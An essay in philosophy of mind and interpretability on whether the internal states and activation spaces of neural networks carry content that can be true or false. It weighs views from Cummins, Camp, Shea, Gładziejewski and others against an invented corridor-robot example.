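# Whether the structures that guide a neural network's behaviour have content that can be true or false

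## What it means for an internal state to have content

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. These numbers depend on the input and on the connections between the layers, which are adjusted through training rather than written by engineers. The numbers often form orderly patterns, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them, have found some that correspond to things outside the network, such as a vertical edge in an image, the positive tone of a review, or the Golden Gate Bridge.

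Some of these researchers also describe networks as knowing or believing things. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) decoded whether sentences were true or false from the internal numbers of a language model (a network trained on text), and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask whether to take such claims at face value.

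Suppose that some structure inside a network really does shape what the network does. Does that structure have a content that could be true or false? Perhaps it is more like a map, which is good or bad by degrees. Perhaps it is closer to an instruction. Or perhaps it has no content at all, just as a key has no content about the lock it opens. The dispute is older than the technology. In a paper that came out in 1931, the year after he died, the philosopher Frank Ramsey called beliefs maps by which we steer, and, as Artiga (2026) recounts, many philosophers have since explored the likeness between cognitive states and maps. (Artiga himself doubts that the concept they built on it can do the work they ask of it.)

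### A robot in a corridor

In an invented example, a robot stands in a corridor in front of door A. Doors B, C and D are 1, 2 and 3 metres further along. Someone types a door's letter, and a small trained network turns the letter into a single number in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output. A motor stage then drives the robot that many metres from A. The trip succeeds if the robot stops within 0.15 metres of the chosen door.

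| Door | Position (m) | Hidden value | Error (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | success |
| B | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | success |
| C | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | success |
| D | 3 | 3.2 | 0.2 | miss |

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that one layer holds while a network processes an input. The list has one entry here and thousands in a large language model.

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that carries a content, from the *content*, which is what the state is about. A written sentence has ink marks as its vehicle, and its content may be that roses are red. In the robot's network, the vehicle is the value 3.2, and its content, if it has one, presumably has something to do with door D. Williams and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. Researchers sometimes use it for a direction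 in activation space (roughly, a particular mixture of the numbers in the vector) and sometimes for the thing in the input, such as a curve or a bridge. This ambiguity matters because someone can locate a vehicle precisely and still not know which of several contents it has.

### Truth, accuracy and direction of fit

A state can have content without being *truth-apt*, that is, able to be true or false. The concept *dog* is about dogs, but it makes no sense to ask whether *dog* is true. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) calls such contents subpropositional and contrasts them with propositional ones, such as that a cab is approaching, which correspond to a state of affairs. Many of the features that interpretability researchers name look subpropositional. A direction in a network could stand for the Golden Gate Bridge without anything in the network being true or false about the bridge.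 The network would also need to combine such contents into facts, and Williams and colleagues list how models do this, if they do, as an open question. Even something in the form of a sentence can lack a truth value. "All blergs floop", an example from *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), has none because its content is nonsense.

A map's accuracy comes in degrees and can vary along several dimensions at once. A street map might put one bridge fifty metres too far north but be fine elsewhere, and it might be good on distances but poor on street names. Adding a standard of accuracy always produces a claim that is true or false. For example, "each door is within 0.15 metres of where its hidden value puts it" is false. A fair amount of the disagreement about truth and accuracy depends on whether such a claim was already part of the map or the reader supplied it.

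*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content does not fit how things are. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that any good theory of content must account for misrepresentation, since people appeal to content largely to explain success and failure. For example, a man misses his train because he wrongly thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. A rat sets off in the wrong direction and never reaches the food because cells in its hippocampus misrepresent where it is. Shea also finds this kind of explanation deeply puzzling. Whether the cells' firing is correct depends on the world outside the rat and seems to make no difference to how one cell activates the next, yet it is supposed to explain what the rat does.

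The examples so far have had *descriptive* content, which is correct when it fits the world. *Directive* content is satisfied when behaviour makes the world fit it. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, and Thompson (1998) retells it in *Intention*. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, listing what he puts in his basket. If his list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses it to distinguish believing, suspecting and expecting from desiring, wishing and hoping. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, find Anscombe's story useful but reject the theories of belief and desire that others have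 built on it.

Nobody inside a neural network can be asked whether a state is meant to describe or to direct, so Shea distinguishes the two by what the state does for the system. A state is directive if its job is to bring about a condition, so that there would be no point in having the state if the condition already held. It is descriptive if the system's success depends on the condition holding independently of the state. Some states do both jobs, and Ruth Millikan named these pushmi-pullyu representations. The usual example is the honeybee's nectar dance, which correlates with the location of nectar and sends other bees there.

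The corridor robot's number, 3.2, can be read in three ways, and the number and the movement of the wheels are the same under each. If it means that door D is 3.2 metres along the corridor, it is false. If it is an instruction to drive 3.2 metres, the robot carries it out every time. If it is an instruction to get to door D, the robot fails.

### When one structure mirrors another

Why would anyone think that 3.2 is about a door's position in the first place? The obvious reason is that the four values are laid out rather as the doors are. The precise notion is *structural correspondence*. Take a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation S among those. The two correspond if there is a function f from the vehicles onto the things such that, for every pair of vehicles v₁ and v₂,

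R(v₁, v₂) if and only if S(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

This is Shea's definition with the letters changed. It allows f to map two vehicles to the same thing, so f need not be one-to-one.

For the robot, let f map 0.0 to door A, 1.1 to B, 1.9 to C and 3.2 to D. If R stands for "is smaller than" and S for "is nearer the start than", the condition holds for all six pairs. If R stands for "differs by d from" and S for "is d metres from", it fails for all six. For example, the values for B and C differ by 0.8 and those for C and D by 1.3, but the doors in each pair are 1 metre apart. The distances correspond only approximately, which Shea's account permits. Whether there is anything wrong with 3.2 therefore depends on the relation chosen. It is in the correct place in the order, but it is the least accurate of the four values as a distance from the start.

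The definition allows any choice of relation, so correspondences are very easy to find. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under certain mappings, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. Nobody thinks the pebbles were a map of India. The usual definition of a *structural representation*, a state that represents at least partly through a structural correspondence, therefore adds a condition. In Artiga's rough version, some mechanism must use the correspondence to accomplish a task.

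Correlation, like correspondence, does not pick out a single content for a state. Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty in 1984, and philosophers now call it the disjunction problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs cause a certain state in someone's head, and so do foxes in bad light. Intuitively, the state means *dog* and the fox causes an error, but the state correlates with *dog or fox* too, and on that reading there is no error. Picking the content that the state best predicts makes the problem worse, because a disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts: P(dog or fox | state) ≥ P(dog | state). If the content included every cause, the state could never be wrong. Several theories propose ways to exclude the fox, but none is generally accepted.

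### Three uses of the word "representation"

Scientists mean different things by "representations" in brains and networks, and some of these scientists do not need to account for the fox example. Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the uses of the term into three levels.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, meaning that the two are statistically dependent and the dependence is not spurious. For example, any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Machine learning researchers commonly use the term this way, which lets them study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling a philosophical argument.

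Level 2 adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that the system could use, or both. The output of the retina carries information about which object is in view, but in so tangled a form that later stages must do a lot of work to extract it. The usual test of format is whether a simple decoder can read the property off. (In work on networks such a decoder is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from activation vectors.)

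Level 3 requires that the system use the state, meaning that the state affects later processing or behaviour. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its brain carry information about motion. Researchers working at Level 3 count one of these parts as representing motion only if an *intervention*, a deliberate change to its activity, changes the monkey's judgement.

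Baker and colleagues say they are not ranking the levels, since each suits different research. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used when publishing. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published at, and none reported the reverse.

The differences matter for the question of truth because Level 1 has no room for error. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire, but if there is no fire, the smoke just fails to carry that information rather than carrying false information. Baker and colleagues give the example of prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer's visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so they carry the same amount of information. This is true even though the wearer reaches left for things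 on the right, a mistake naturally explained by saying that the visual system misrepresents where things are.

The corridor example also shows that measuring information can't reveal what is wrong with the value 3.2. If all four letters are equally likely, the hidden value carries two bits of information about which door someone has typed, the maximum possible. Changing 3.2 to the correct 3.0 leaves that amount the same, and so does swapping the values for A and D, even though the swap sends the robot to the wrong end of the corridor.

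At Level 2 error becomes possible, because there is now a task to fail at or a decoder that can be wrong. But the researcher has to choose the task or decoder. For example, a least-squares line from the hidden values to the doors' positions puts door D at about 3.07 metres, well within tolerance, and door C at about 1.83 metres, just outside it. A researcher relying on that decoder would conclude that the problem is with door C, which the robot reaches without difficulty.

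Level 3 concerns the raw value because the motor stage uses that value rather than the fitted line. On Baker and colleagues' account, the state responsible for an error is one whose effects would have been appropriate if the world had been different. The value 3.2 qualifies, since the robot's behaviour would have been right for a door at 3.2 metres. But the error could also be diagnosed as *misuse*, which their account allows for, where nothing is wrong with the information and a later stage handles it badly. An engineer could fix the miss at D by leaving 3.2 alone and teaching the motor stage to stop at 3.0 when it receives that value. Showing that a system uses a state also doesn't establish what the state is about. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain mediates its snapping at prey, but they still disagree about whether the content is closer to "frog food" or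 to "small moving objects".

### Four descriptions of the robot

People who hold that maps and activation spaces can be accurate but never true will call the four values a small map of the corridor, exact at A and 20 centimetres out at D, but they won't call any of the values false. Others tie content to *exploitation*, a system's use of a correspondence in a way that explains its success. They will say that the values are about where the doors are, because the match between values and distances explains the three successful trips, and that 3.2 misrepresents D. A sceptic about content will say that the letter, the number and the motor already account for all four stops, including the miss, so calling the number "about" the corridor adds nothing. Defenders of *belief-like states*, which have truth conditions and play enough of a belief's role in reasoning and action, will say that a number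 used for only one task doesn't qualify. They will add that a state with the content *door D is 3.2 metres along* could be a false belief of sorts if the network also used it to work out which of two doors is nearer, or to plan a route with several stops.

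## The view that maps and activation spaces are accurate, not true

The argument that a map can be accurate but never true starts from a theory about sentences. On this theory, the meaning of a sentence is the condition under which it would be true, and understanding the sentence means knowing that condition. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed the theory in the 1960s, and it soon became almost the only theory of meaning that philosophers worked on, according to Robert Cummins in *Truth and Meaning* (2002). Cummins calls it Davidson's Conjecture and thinks it is probably false.

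What bothers him is its effect on theories of the mind. If sentences mean truth conditions, and if understanding a sentence takes a mental state with the same meaning, then mental states must have truth conditions as well. The standard method for working out the truth conditions of a complex expression from its parts, which comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, applies only to things built like sentences. So the conjecture leads to the conclusion that thoughts are sentences in the head. Cummins argues in the other direction. He looks at what people need in their heads in order to understand words, finds nothing there that has truth conditions, and infers that truth has little to do with understanding. (He allows that English sentences may have truth conditions all the same.)

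### Concepts as know-how

To understand the word "elevator", someone must know a little about elevators, such as that they are small rooms that move up and down a shaft and that people call them with a button. On Cummins's view, this knowledge is the concept of an elevator. Elevators are its topic, much as horses are the topic of a book about horses, but it doesn't refer to them in the way the word "elevator" does.

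Bodies of knowledge don't combine as words do. A simple rule can combine a term for striped things with a term for fish to make a term for striped fish. No comparable rule turns a theory of stripes and a theory of fish into a theory of striped fish, and denying a theory of fish doesn't produce a theory of everything that isn't a fish.

A believer in mental sentences might answer that the mind also has a symbol for each topic, and that the symbols do combine. Cummins replies with a story about someone who goes to a barn to milk a cow. To produce the mental symbol for *cow* at the right moment, this person must already know what cows look like. The symbol then doesn't help them find the udder, because an arbitrary symbol carries no information about cows, so they have to use their knowledge of cows again.

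This argument is persuasive about the role the knowledge plays, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is neither true nor false. A theory of cows could be a set of sentences, each true or false, even if theories don't merge by Tarski's rules. Cummins must also claim that the knowledge isn't in sentences at all, and he turns to neural networks to support this.

A trained network keeps its long-term knowledge in its connection weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each unit affects the next. Cummins suggests, in what he calls wild speculation, thinking of these weights as a kind of know-how. One of his examples is NetTalk, an early network that pronounced English text. Having the concept of a shoe would then mean knowing how to recognise shoes, how people wear them and how to describe them. Describing is also a skill on this account, since the network would produce a description to suit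 the occasion rather than look up a stored sentence. This fits the fact that people describe the same thing differently at different times. A skill, such as riding a bicycle, is good or bad by degrees rather than true or false.

Cummins admitted that no one in 2002 knew how a network could combine its know-how about brown things with its know-how about shoes, as needed, to understand "brown shoe". Today's language models handle such phrases easily, although Williams and colleagues still consider how models combine contents an open question. This success removes a practical doubt about Cummins's view but doesn't confirm it, since a network might handle the phrase by building something sentence-like inside itself.

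### Churchland's maps of similarity

Cummins illustrates what such a network represents with an example from Paul Churchland, a philosopher who long argued that brains think with patterns of activation rather than with sentences. A small network learns to sort faces into four families by resemblance. Each face produces an activation vector at the hidden layer, which is a point in activation space. Training moves the points for each family closer together until they form four clusters, each around a central point that Churchland calls a prototype. The less alike two faces are, the farther apart their points now lie. In a larger face-recognition network built by Garrison Cottrell, the points for female faces tended to lie nearer to each other than to those for male faces.

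Aarre Laakso and Cottrell found that networks trained on the same task developed very similar geometry, even when their inputs were encoded differently or their hidden layers differed in size. Cummins takes this as a sign that the set of faces has an objective structure, which the networks learn to mirror.

Churchland applied the idea to the whole brain in his book *Plato's Camera* (2012). The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that he treats the brain as a large collection of high-dimensional maps, one for each domain, and that recognising a face is heightened activity in one region of the face map. The Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026) recommends him to readers trying to understand AI. It stresses that the maps are of similarities and differences, not of a territory, and that they have as many dimensions as the layer has units.

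A paper map shows every place at once, but a network processing one photograph occupies a single point in its activation space. The whole space resembles a map, and the current point is more like a pin stuck in it. If a Smith's face lands in the Jones cluster, the pin is in the wrong place, and it seems natural to say that the network has taken something false to be the case. If the space puts two cousins' faces somewhat too far apart, the natural word is "distorted". Cummins's claim is about the space, and it is less obvious that it also holds for the current point.

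### Why Cummins gave up on possible worlds

Philosophers usually say that a belief is true or false because its content is a *proposition*. A proposition is whatever fixes a truth condition. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that there is little agreement about what else it is. Robert Stalnaker gives the most accommodating answer. He treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could be.

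Cummins once thought that this let pictures express propositions too. A picture of a red barn beside a pond fits some possible worlds and not others, so it picks out a set of worlds, and that set is its proposition. He later decided that "fits" was hiding the problem. In one world the barn is slightly darker than in the picture, in another it is a little wider, and in a third it is wider but the colour is perfect. The picture fits each of these worlds to some extent. Cummins describes the result as a kind of shading along several dimensions. In symbols, the picture doesn't give a set of worlds but a function that assigns a list of errors to each world w,

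e(w) = (e₁(w), e₂(w), …, eₙ(w)),

with one entry for size, another for colour, and so on. Nothing in this function marks where fitting stops. Since Cummins couldn't think of a more generous notion of proposition than Stalnaker's, he concluded that most non-linguistic representations, and perhaps all of them, express no proposition and are neither true nor false. He includes maps, diagrams, graphs and partitioned activation spaces.

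Cummins thinks that maps and activation spaces have content even though they are neither true nor false, because they represent how things are more or less accurately. Collins, in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, also holds that representational states are neither true nor false, but describes them as lacking content for that reason. The disagreement is partly over the word "content", but Cummins's usage has the advantage of allowing that a map can be wrong.

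Cummins credits John Haugeland for the break between pictures and propositions. In *Representational Genera*, Haugeland sorts representations into very broad kinds, including the logical, such as natural languages, logical calculi and programming languages, and the iconic, such as pictures, maps, scale models and analog computers. According to The Brains Blog's *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, the usual account is that these kinds differ in how they relate to their content, so a picture of a dog and a sentence describing the dog can have the same content. Cummins instead learns from Haugeland that each kind is suited to its own contents and that translation between kinds is always rough.

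Not everyone accepts this view. Greenberg (2021), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, distinguishes iconic from symbolic signs by the rules that connect a sign to its content, not by the content itself. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, points out that an extremely long sentence could give the colour of every pixel in a map, in enough detail for someone to redraw it. Nobody could use that sentence to find their way to the station, but it is hard to see what information about the town it leaves out.

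### Two maps that cannot be ranked

Having several dimensions raises a problem of its own, which an invented example brings out. Two maps cover a town with twenty streets.

| Map | Average error in position | Street names correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor's map | 5 m | 14 of 20 |
| Postal map | 40 m | 20 of 20 |

To rank them overall, someone could score each quality from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Suppose that an average error of 100 metres scores 0 and no error scores 1. The surveyor's map then gets 0.95 for position and 0.70 for names, and the postal map gets 0.60 and 1.00. If position has weight w and names have weight 1 − w, the totals are

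surveyor's map: 0.95w + 0.70(1 − w) = 0.70 + 0.25w
postal map: 0.60w + 1.00(1 − w) = 1.00 − 0.40w.

The surveyor's map scores higher if w is above about 0.46. But the choice of 100 metres as the error that scores 0 was arbitrary. If 50 metres scores 0 instead, the position scores become 0.90 and 0.20, and the surveyor's map scores higher whenever w is above 0.30. So when w is 0.4, the postal map is better on the 100-metre scale and the surveyor's map is better on the 50-metre scale. Neither map contains a weight or a scale. A third map with an average error of 3 metres and every name correct would be better than both, so some pairs of maps can be ranked, but not all.

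Cummins expects such standoffs to be common because greater accuracy in one respect often means less accuracy in another. The centre of the retina is better at picking up detail and colour but less sensitive to dim light. A one-page map with every street in London is either too big to use in a car or too small to read without a magnifying glass.

This part of his case is weaker than it looks. Two history books can be as hard to rank as two maps, if one is better on dates and the other on names, yet every sentence in both books is true or false. Camp similarly observes that it is often as natural to judge a book for accuracy as for truth. Any large collection of claims can be impossible to rank, so if maps are special, it must be because their accuracy comes in degrees within each dimension.

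### Setting a tolerance

An engineer would deal with that grading by choosing a tolerance. For each dimension i, pick a largest acceptable error τᵢ. The map then picks out the set

P = {w : eᵢ(w) ≤ τᵢ for every i},

the possible worlds in which none of its errors is too big. This is a set of worlds with a sharp edge, exactly what Cummins said a picture doesn't supply, so a map together with a tolerance does express a proposition. Looser tolerances give larger sets, and the map on its own gives the whole nested family of them. To resist this, Cummins has to say that nothing about the map selects one member of the family.

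The same disagreement came up in the comments on The Brains Blog's *Anxiety about the internal*. Anne Jaap Jacobson, who wrote the post, argues that similarity is badly suited to giving two-valued truth conditions. A commenter replied with the example of a toddler's blocky toy plane and a hobbyist's detailed model of the same aircraft. The toddler needs less accuracy than the hobbyist, and the models don't switch from false to true at any point as they improve. But each model has conditions under which it is accurate, and the commenter thought, roughly as Cummins does, that these are close enough to truth conditions to count as content.

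At the corridor robot's tolerance of 0.15 metres, its hidden values are accurate for A, B and C but not for D, where the error is 0.2 metres. At a tolerance of 0.25 metres they would be accurate for all four, and at 0.05 metres only for A.

Whoever decided what counts as a successful trip chose the figure of 0.15, which appears nowhere in the network. If the building's owner put in wider doors and the engineers relaxed the standard to 0.25 metres, the value 3.2 would go from false to true, although neither the network nor the door's position had changed. A defender of Cummins's view can fairly object that this is a strange way for a representation to become true.

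This is less strange if ordinary statements behave the same way, as Camp thinks they do. She notes that people's judgements of truth often depend on their interests and the context. If a station is 2.1 kilometres away, "The station is two kilometres away" is true enough for a walker, but not for someone laying the track. A speaker and a listener share a sense of what the statement is for, which settles how precise it must be. A network with one hidden value has no conversation to settle this. Theories that tie content to a system's use of a correspondence can instead take the tolerance from the precision that the task requires. Without this or some other substitute, the tolerance comes from the engineer, and so does the proposition.

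Setting a tolerance still leaves open what should be judged true or false. If the whole set of values counts as one claim, that claim is false at 0.15 metres, because one door is out. This verdict is a poor guide to how well the robot performs, since it succeeds three times out of four. It seems better to judge each claim that someone could read off the values separately, but the result then depends on which claims they read off. Three of the four claims about positions are true. At the same tolerance, only three of the six claims about the distance between two doors are true (A to B, A to C, and B to D). All six claims about which of two doors comes first are true.

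The positions of B and C are both acceptable, but the distance between them isn't, because the two errors point in opposite directions and add up to 0.2 metres. This is consistent, since two positions that are each accurate to within 0.15 metres only guarantee a distance accurate to within 0.30 metres. But anyone who drops the tolerances and treats the values as simply true will draw false conclusions from true premises.

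The tolerance objection therefore succeeds against the claim that maps and activation spaces never give anyone anything true or false. It has less force against a more careful version of Cummins's view. On that version, the claims drawn from a map or activation space are true or false, but the map or space itself is only more or less accurate until someone or something fixes a question and a standard.

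### Truth conditions without subject and predicate

Other philosophers have tried to give truth conditions to maps directly. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi proposed in 1999 that the regions of a map work like names and its colours like predicates. On their theory, as *Maps and Meaning* explains it, the blue on a world map is true if and only if the places it covers are ocean and the places it leaves uncovered aren't. The whole map is true if and only if every colour on it is true.

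*Maps and Meaning* objects that this theory can't explain how people understand maps they have never seen. On this theory, someone who understands n single-colour layers can understand only the 2ⁿ maps that consist of some selection of those layers. With one blue layer and one green layer, that makes four maps, including the blank one. Moving a coastline slightly makes a new region, which would be like a new name the reader has yet to learn, but people read redrawn coastlines without trouble.

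Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, argues against comparing map colours to predicates. If a map uses a marker for mountains, leaving the marker off a place signifies that the place has no mountains. He calls this the Absence Intuition. Sentences don't work like this, since "Everest is a mountain" doesn't imply that nothing else is. Rescorla infers that putting a marker on a map is a different operation from attaching a predicate to a name.

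Camp agrees with his conclusion but has doubts about this argument for it. If a host sketches the route from a hotel to a party and marks the petrol station just before a left turn, guests don't conclude that it is the only one on the way. She argues instead from how maps combine information. A sentence can join almost any predicate to almost any subject, but a marker on a map can only convey that something is at a place. A map can't convey that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without also showing where those people are.

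She also points out that moving one marker on a map changes its represented distance and direction from every other marker at once. It is physically impossible to move the marker and leave some of those relations out of date. With a list of sentences, it is easy and common to update some relations and miss others.

The corridor values have this feature. Changing 3.2 to 3.0 changes the distances from D to the other three doors in one step and brings all three within 0.15 metres of the actual distances. A list of the six distances would need three separate corrections, and an editor could miss one.

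Camp still thinks that maps have truth conditions. She thinks Casati and Varzi got these roughly right for the simple maps they considered, and were wrong only about the maps' structure. She suggests that a map is true if there is some region of the world where the things it marks are arranged in a way that preserves the relevant spatial relations. So, on her view, a map can have a truth value without having sentence-like structure, a distinction Cummins does not make. The relevant relations need to be specified, however, because the robot's four values, taken together, are true if "relevant" means order but not if it means exact distance.

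Camp's chapter is about external, physical maps and sets minds aside, but she allows that something in a computer or a brain could be a map if its function is to represent a spatial domain and its parts update in the way described. Machines can compute over such maps. *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009) describes navigation models from robotics whose maps have a geometric rather than logical structure. *Mapping content* argues that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate probably differ in structure from beliefs. On Camp's account, these maps could still be true or false despite that difference.

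### Whether predication is itself structural

Shea thinks that sentences and maps combine their parts in deeply different ways. In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), he defines structural representation more strictly than he defined correspondence in his earlier book, by requiring that a relation among the vehicles itself represent a relation among the things represented. On a hiking map, the closeness of contour lines represents steepness, so the mapmaker can't also use it to represent something unrelated, such as the colour of the ground. Predication, the joining of a subject to a predicate, has no such restriction, so Shea concludes that it isn't structural representation.

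In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Heemskerk and Piccinini set out and answer his two arguments. One is a regress associated with F. H. Bradley. If "that orange is round" worked like a map, the relation between the subject and the predicate would have to represent a relation between the orange and its roundness. But if that relation is a further item alongside the orange and the roundness, something else must tie all three together, and so on without end. They reply that this puzzle is about how an orange has its roundness, not about how sentences work. However an orange comes to have its roundness, the sentence is true if and only if the orange has it, and the joining of the subject and predicate mirrors that fact.

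Shea also argues that even if predication is structural, it is so much more general than any map that it deserves separate treatment. Heemskerk and Piccinini accept the difference but consider it one of degree. For example, a scheme built on *above* is less restricted than one built on *inside*, because anything in space can be above something else, but not everything can fit inside something else. They put predication at the least restricted end of this range and the sensory simulations people run in imagination at the other.

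The reply makes predication structural only in a thin sense, because the same joining of subject and predicate mirrors every case of a thing having a property. But if the reply works, some structural representations are true or false, so the fact that an activation space represents by its structure doesn't show that it lacks a truth value. If Shea is right instead, he has found a difference in how parts combine, and Camp's case shows that this difference doesn't settle whether the result can be true. Either way, Cummins's conclusion has to rest on grading alone.

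### Judging a model by its purpose

A more radical option is to stop treating either truth or accuracy as the basic standard. *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, a draft paper by Pesonen (2026), starts from scientific models. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predator and prey populations leave out most of what happens in a forest and are, taken literally, false. Biologists use them anyway because they support useful inferences, and more detail would sometimes make a model less useful. Pesonen concludes that users should judge a model by whether it is adequate for their purpose, and that accuracy matters only as far as the purpose requires it. A saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug can represent three Lithuanian cities during a conversation over lunch, and Pesonen thinks it would be out of place to ask whether the pepper mill *really* represents Kaunas.

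The lunch example depends on people deciding what stands for what, but nobody inside a brain does this. Pesonen replaces that decision with goal-directed interaction. An agent that acts repeatedly in one kind of situation learns a model of it, and the model represents the aspects of the situation that matter for the agent's task.

This accounts for the two town maps, since a surveyor and a postal worker will choose different ones and neither has to say which is better overall. It also explains tolerances, which come from the task. The robot's values are adequate for stopping at A, B and C and for telling which of two doors is nearer the start, but not for stopping at D.

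If "adequate" only means that the robot succeeds when it uses the values, then adequacy can't explain why it succeeds. Pesonen says that a model could in principle represent its target even if no part of the model corresponded to anything real, as long as it led to useful inferences. But he adds that this would be virtually impossible in practice, because good inferences depend on capturing something like the target's causal structure. That is plausible, and it suggests that a match between the model and the world explains the robot's success.

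Accuracy can also be explained in terms of truth. Pesonen quotes two other philosophers of science, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for the idea that a model is accurate to the extent that the inferences people draw from it are correct. A correct inference about the world presumably has a true conclusion. For example, a scientist who uses a model to predict next year's hare population makes a claim that is true or false. The corridor robot just drives, without drawing conclusions, so on this account it may contain nothing that can be true or false.

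## The view that structure has content when the system exploits it

A theory of content could also start from the robot's driving. Three of its four trips succeed, apparently because its hidden values match the doors' positions, and many philosophers now think that content comes from matches that explain success in this way. The match has to explain success because a match alone does almost nothing to show that the values have content.

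### A match with everything

The robot's four values rise in the same order as the doors' distances from the start. They also match the order of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars by distance from the Sun, and of the first four King Georges by date of reign. Judged by order alone, the values correspond to the planets and the kings as well as they do to the doors.

Requiring more than a shared order doesn't help if any relation will do. We can pair any four things with the four values and choose any relation S among the things. We can then define a relation R that holds between two values exactly when S holds between the things paired with them, so the values correspond to the things by definition. In this thin sense, a relation on four values is just a set of ordered pairs. There are 16 possible pairs, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, relations, enough to mirror any relation among any four things.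 The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection of this kind against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had argued that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world, and Newman replied that in that case it reveals nothing except how many things there are.

Correspondence is also symmetric. If the values inside a robot correspond to doors, the doors correspond equally well to the values, but nobody thinks that door D represents a number inside the robot.

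Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, gives one reply to both problems. Similarities are common, but similarities that a mechanism needs in order to work are not. This dependence also runs in only one direction, since the robot needs its values to match the doors, but the doors do not depend on the robot.

Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* describes a test for this kind of dependence. If strengthening a correspondence makes the system succeed more often, and weakening it makes the system succeed less often, that is some evidence that the system uses it. Suppose an engineer keeps 0.0 for A and 3.2 for D but gives the four values the relative spacing of the planets, so that B becomes 0.95 and C becomes 1.73. The trip to C ends 0.27 metres short, and the robot reaches only A and B. If the engineer uses the doors' spacing instead,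 with values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, all four trips succeed. By this test, the robot uses the correspondence with the doors, not the ones with the planets or the kings.

### The car with a groove inside it

Gładziejewski asks what a part of a mechanism must do to count as a representation. He takes the question from William Ramsey (not the Frank Ramsey who compared beliefs to maps), who complained in 2007 that cognitive scientists apply the term to parts that don't function as representations. Ramsey thinks a part must work roughly as a map or a fuel gauge does to count as one.

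Gładziejewski proposes four conditions and explains them with a toy car from Cummins. The car has to get through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls. It has no camera, but it contains a groove with the same S shape. As the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel, so the front wheels turn where the track does.

*Structural resemblance* requires that the groove's shape at least partly mirror the track's, and that the car's success depend on this. *Action guidance* requires another part of the car (the consumer, here the steering wheel) to use the groove for a job that the track could make it fail at.

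A key meets these two conditions, since it opens a door only if its shape matches the lock's, but it seems silly to say that it represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds *decouplability*, which requires the vehicle to be able to guide action without being in causal contact with what it represents. A key works only when it is in the lock, whereas the track never touches the groove or the steering wheel. He calls this weak decoupling, because the car as a whole is still on the track. The decoupling would be strong if the car could try out different grooves in a miniature model of itself before it set off.

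Finally, *error detection* requires the system to be able to register that its representation is wrong. The car can't compare its groove with the track from outside, but sensors can count how often it bumps into the walls, and after enough bumps it can stop and select a different groove.

The corridor robot meets the conditions of resemblance and guidance, and its values are weakly decoupled from the doors. But nothing in it detects that it has stopped 20 centimetres past door D. It may still have representations, because Gładziejewski presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient and doesn't claim that each is necessary.

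Gładziejewski later raised a good objection to treating error detection as part of what makes something a representation. In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, he argues that a system can detect a representational error only if a representation was already guiding it. Otherwise it has only detected that an action failed. Adding a sensor to the corridor robot would let it correct the value 3.2, but it is hard to see how the sensor could make the value about door D if it wasn't before.

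### Why guiding action is not enough

That later paper mainly argues against philosophers who think that guiding action is all there is to representing. Mark Bickhard, for example, holds that the content of a state that prepares an action is the set of conditions under which the action would succeed. Gładziejewski replies that this makes content redundant, because anyone who knows which action the state prepares, and when that action succeeds, learns nothing more from being told that the state represents those conditions.

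He supports this with a simulated creature that Randall Beer studied in 2003. Objects fall towards it, and a small evolved network moves it sideways so that it catches circles and avoids diamonds. Beer found no internal state specific to circles or diamonds, only patterns of activity leading towards catching or avoiding, which competed until one prevailed. Those patterns meet Bickhard's conditions, but Beer concluded that nothing in the network was worth calling a representation. Bickhard could reject that conclusion, so this case will mostly persuade people who already agree with Gładziejewski.

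In his other example, three people have to cross a city they don't know. One follows a local, one follows a trail of little red balls, and one uses a map. All three have something to guide them, but only the map seems to represent the city. Gładziejewski attributes this to correspondence, since the map user's success depends on how well the map's layout matches the streets.

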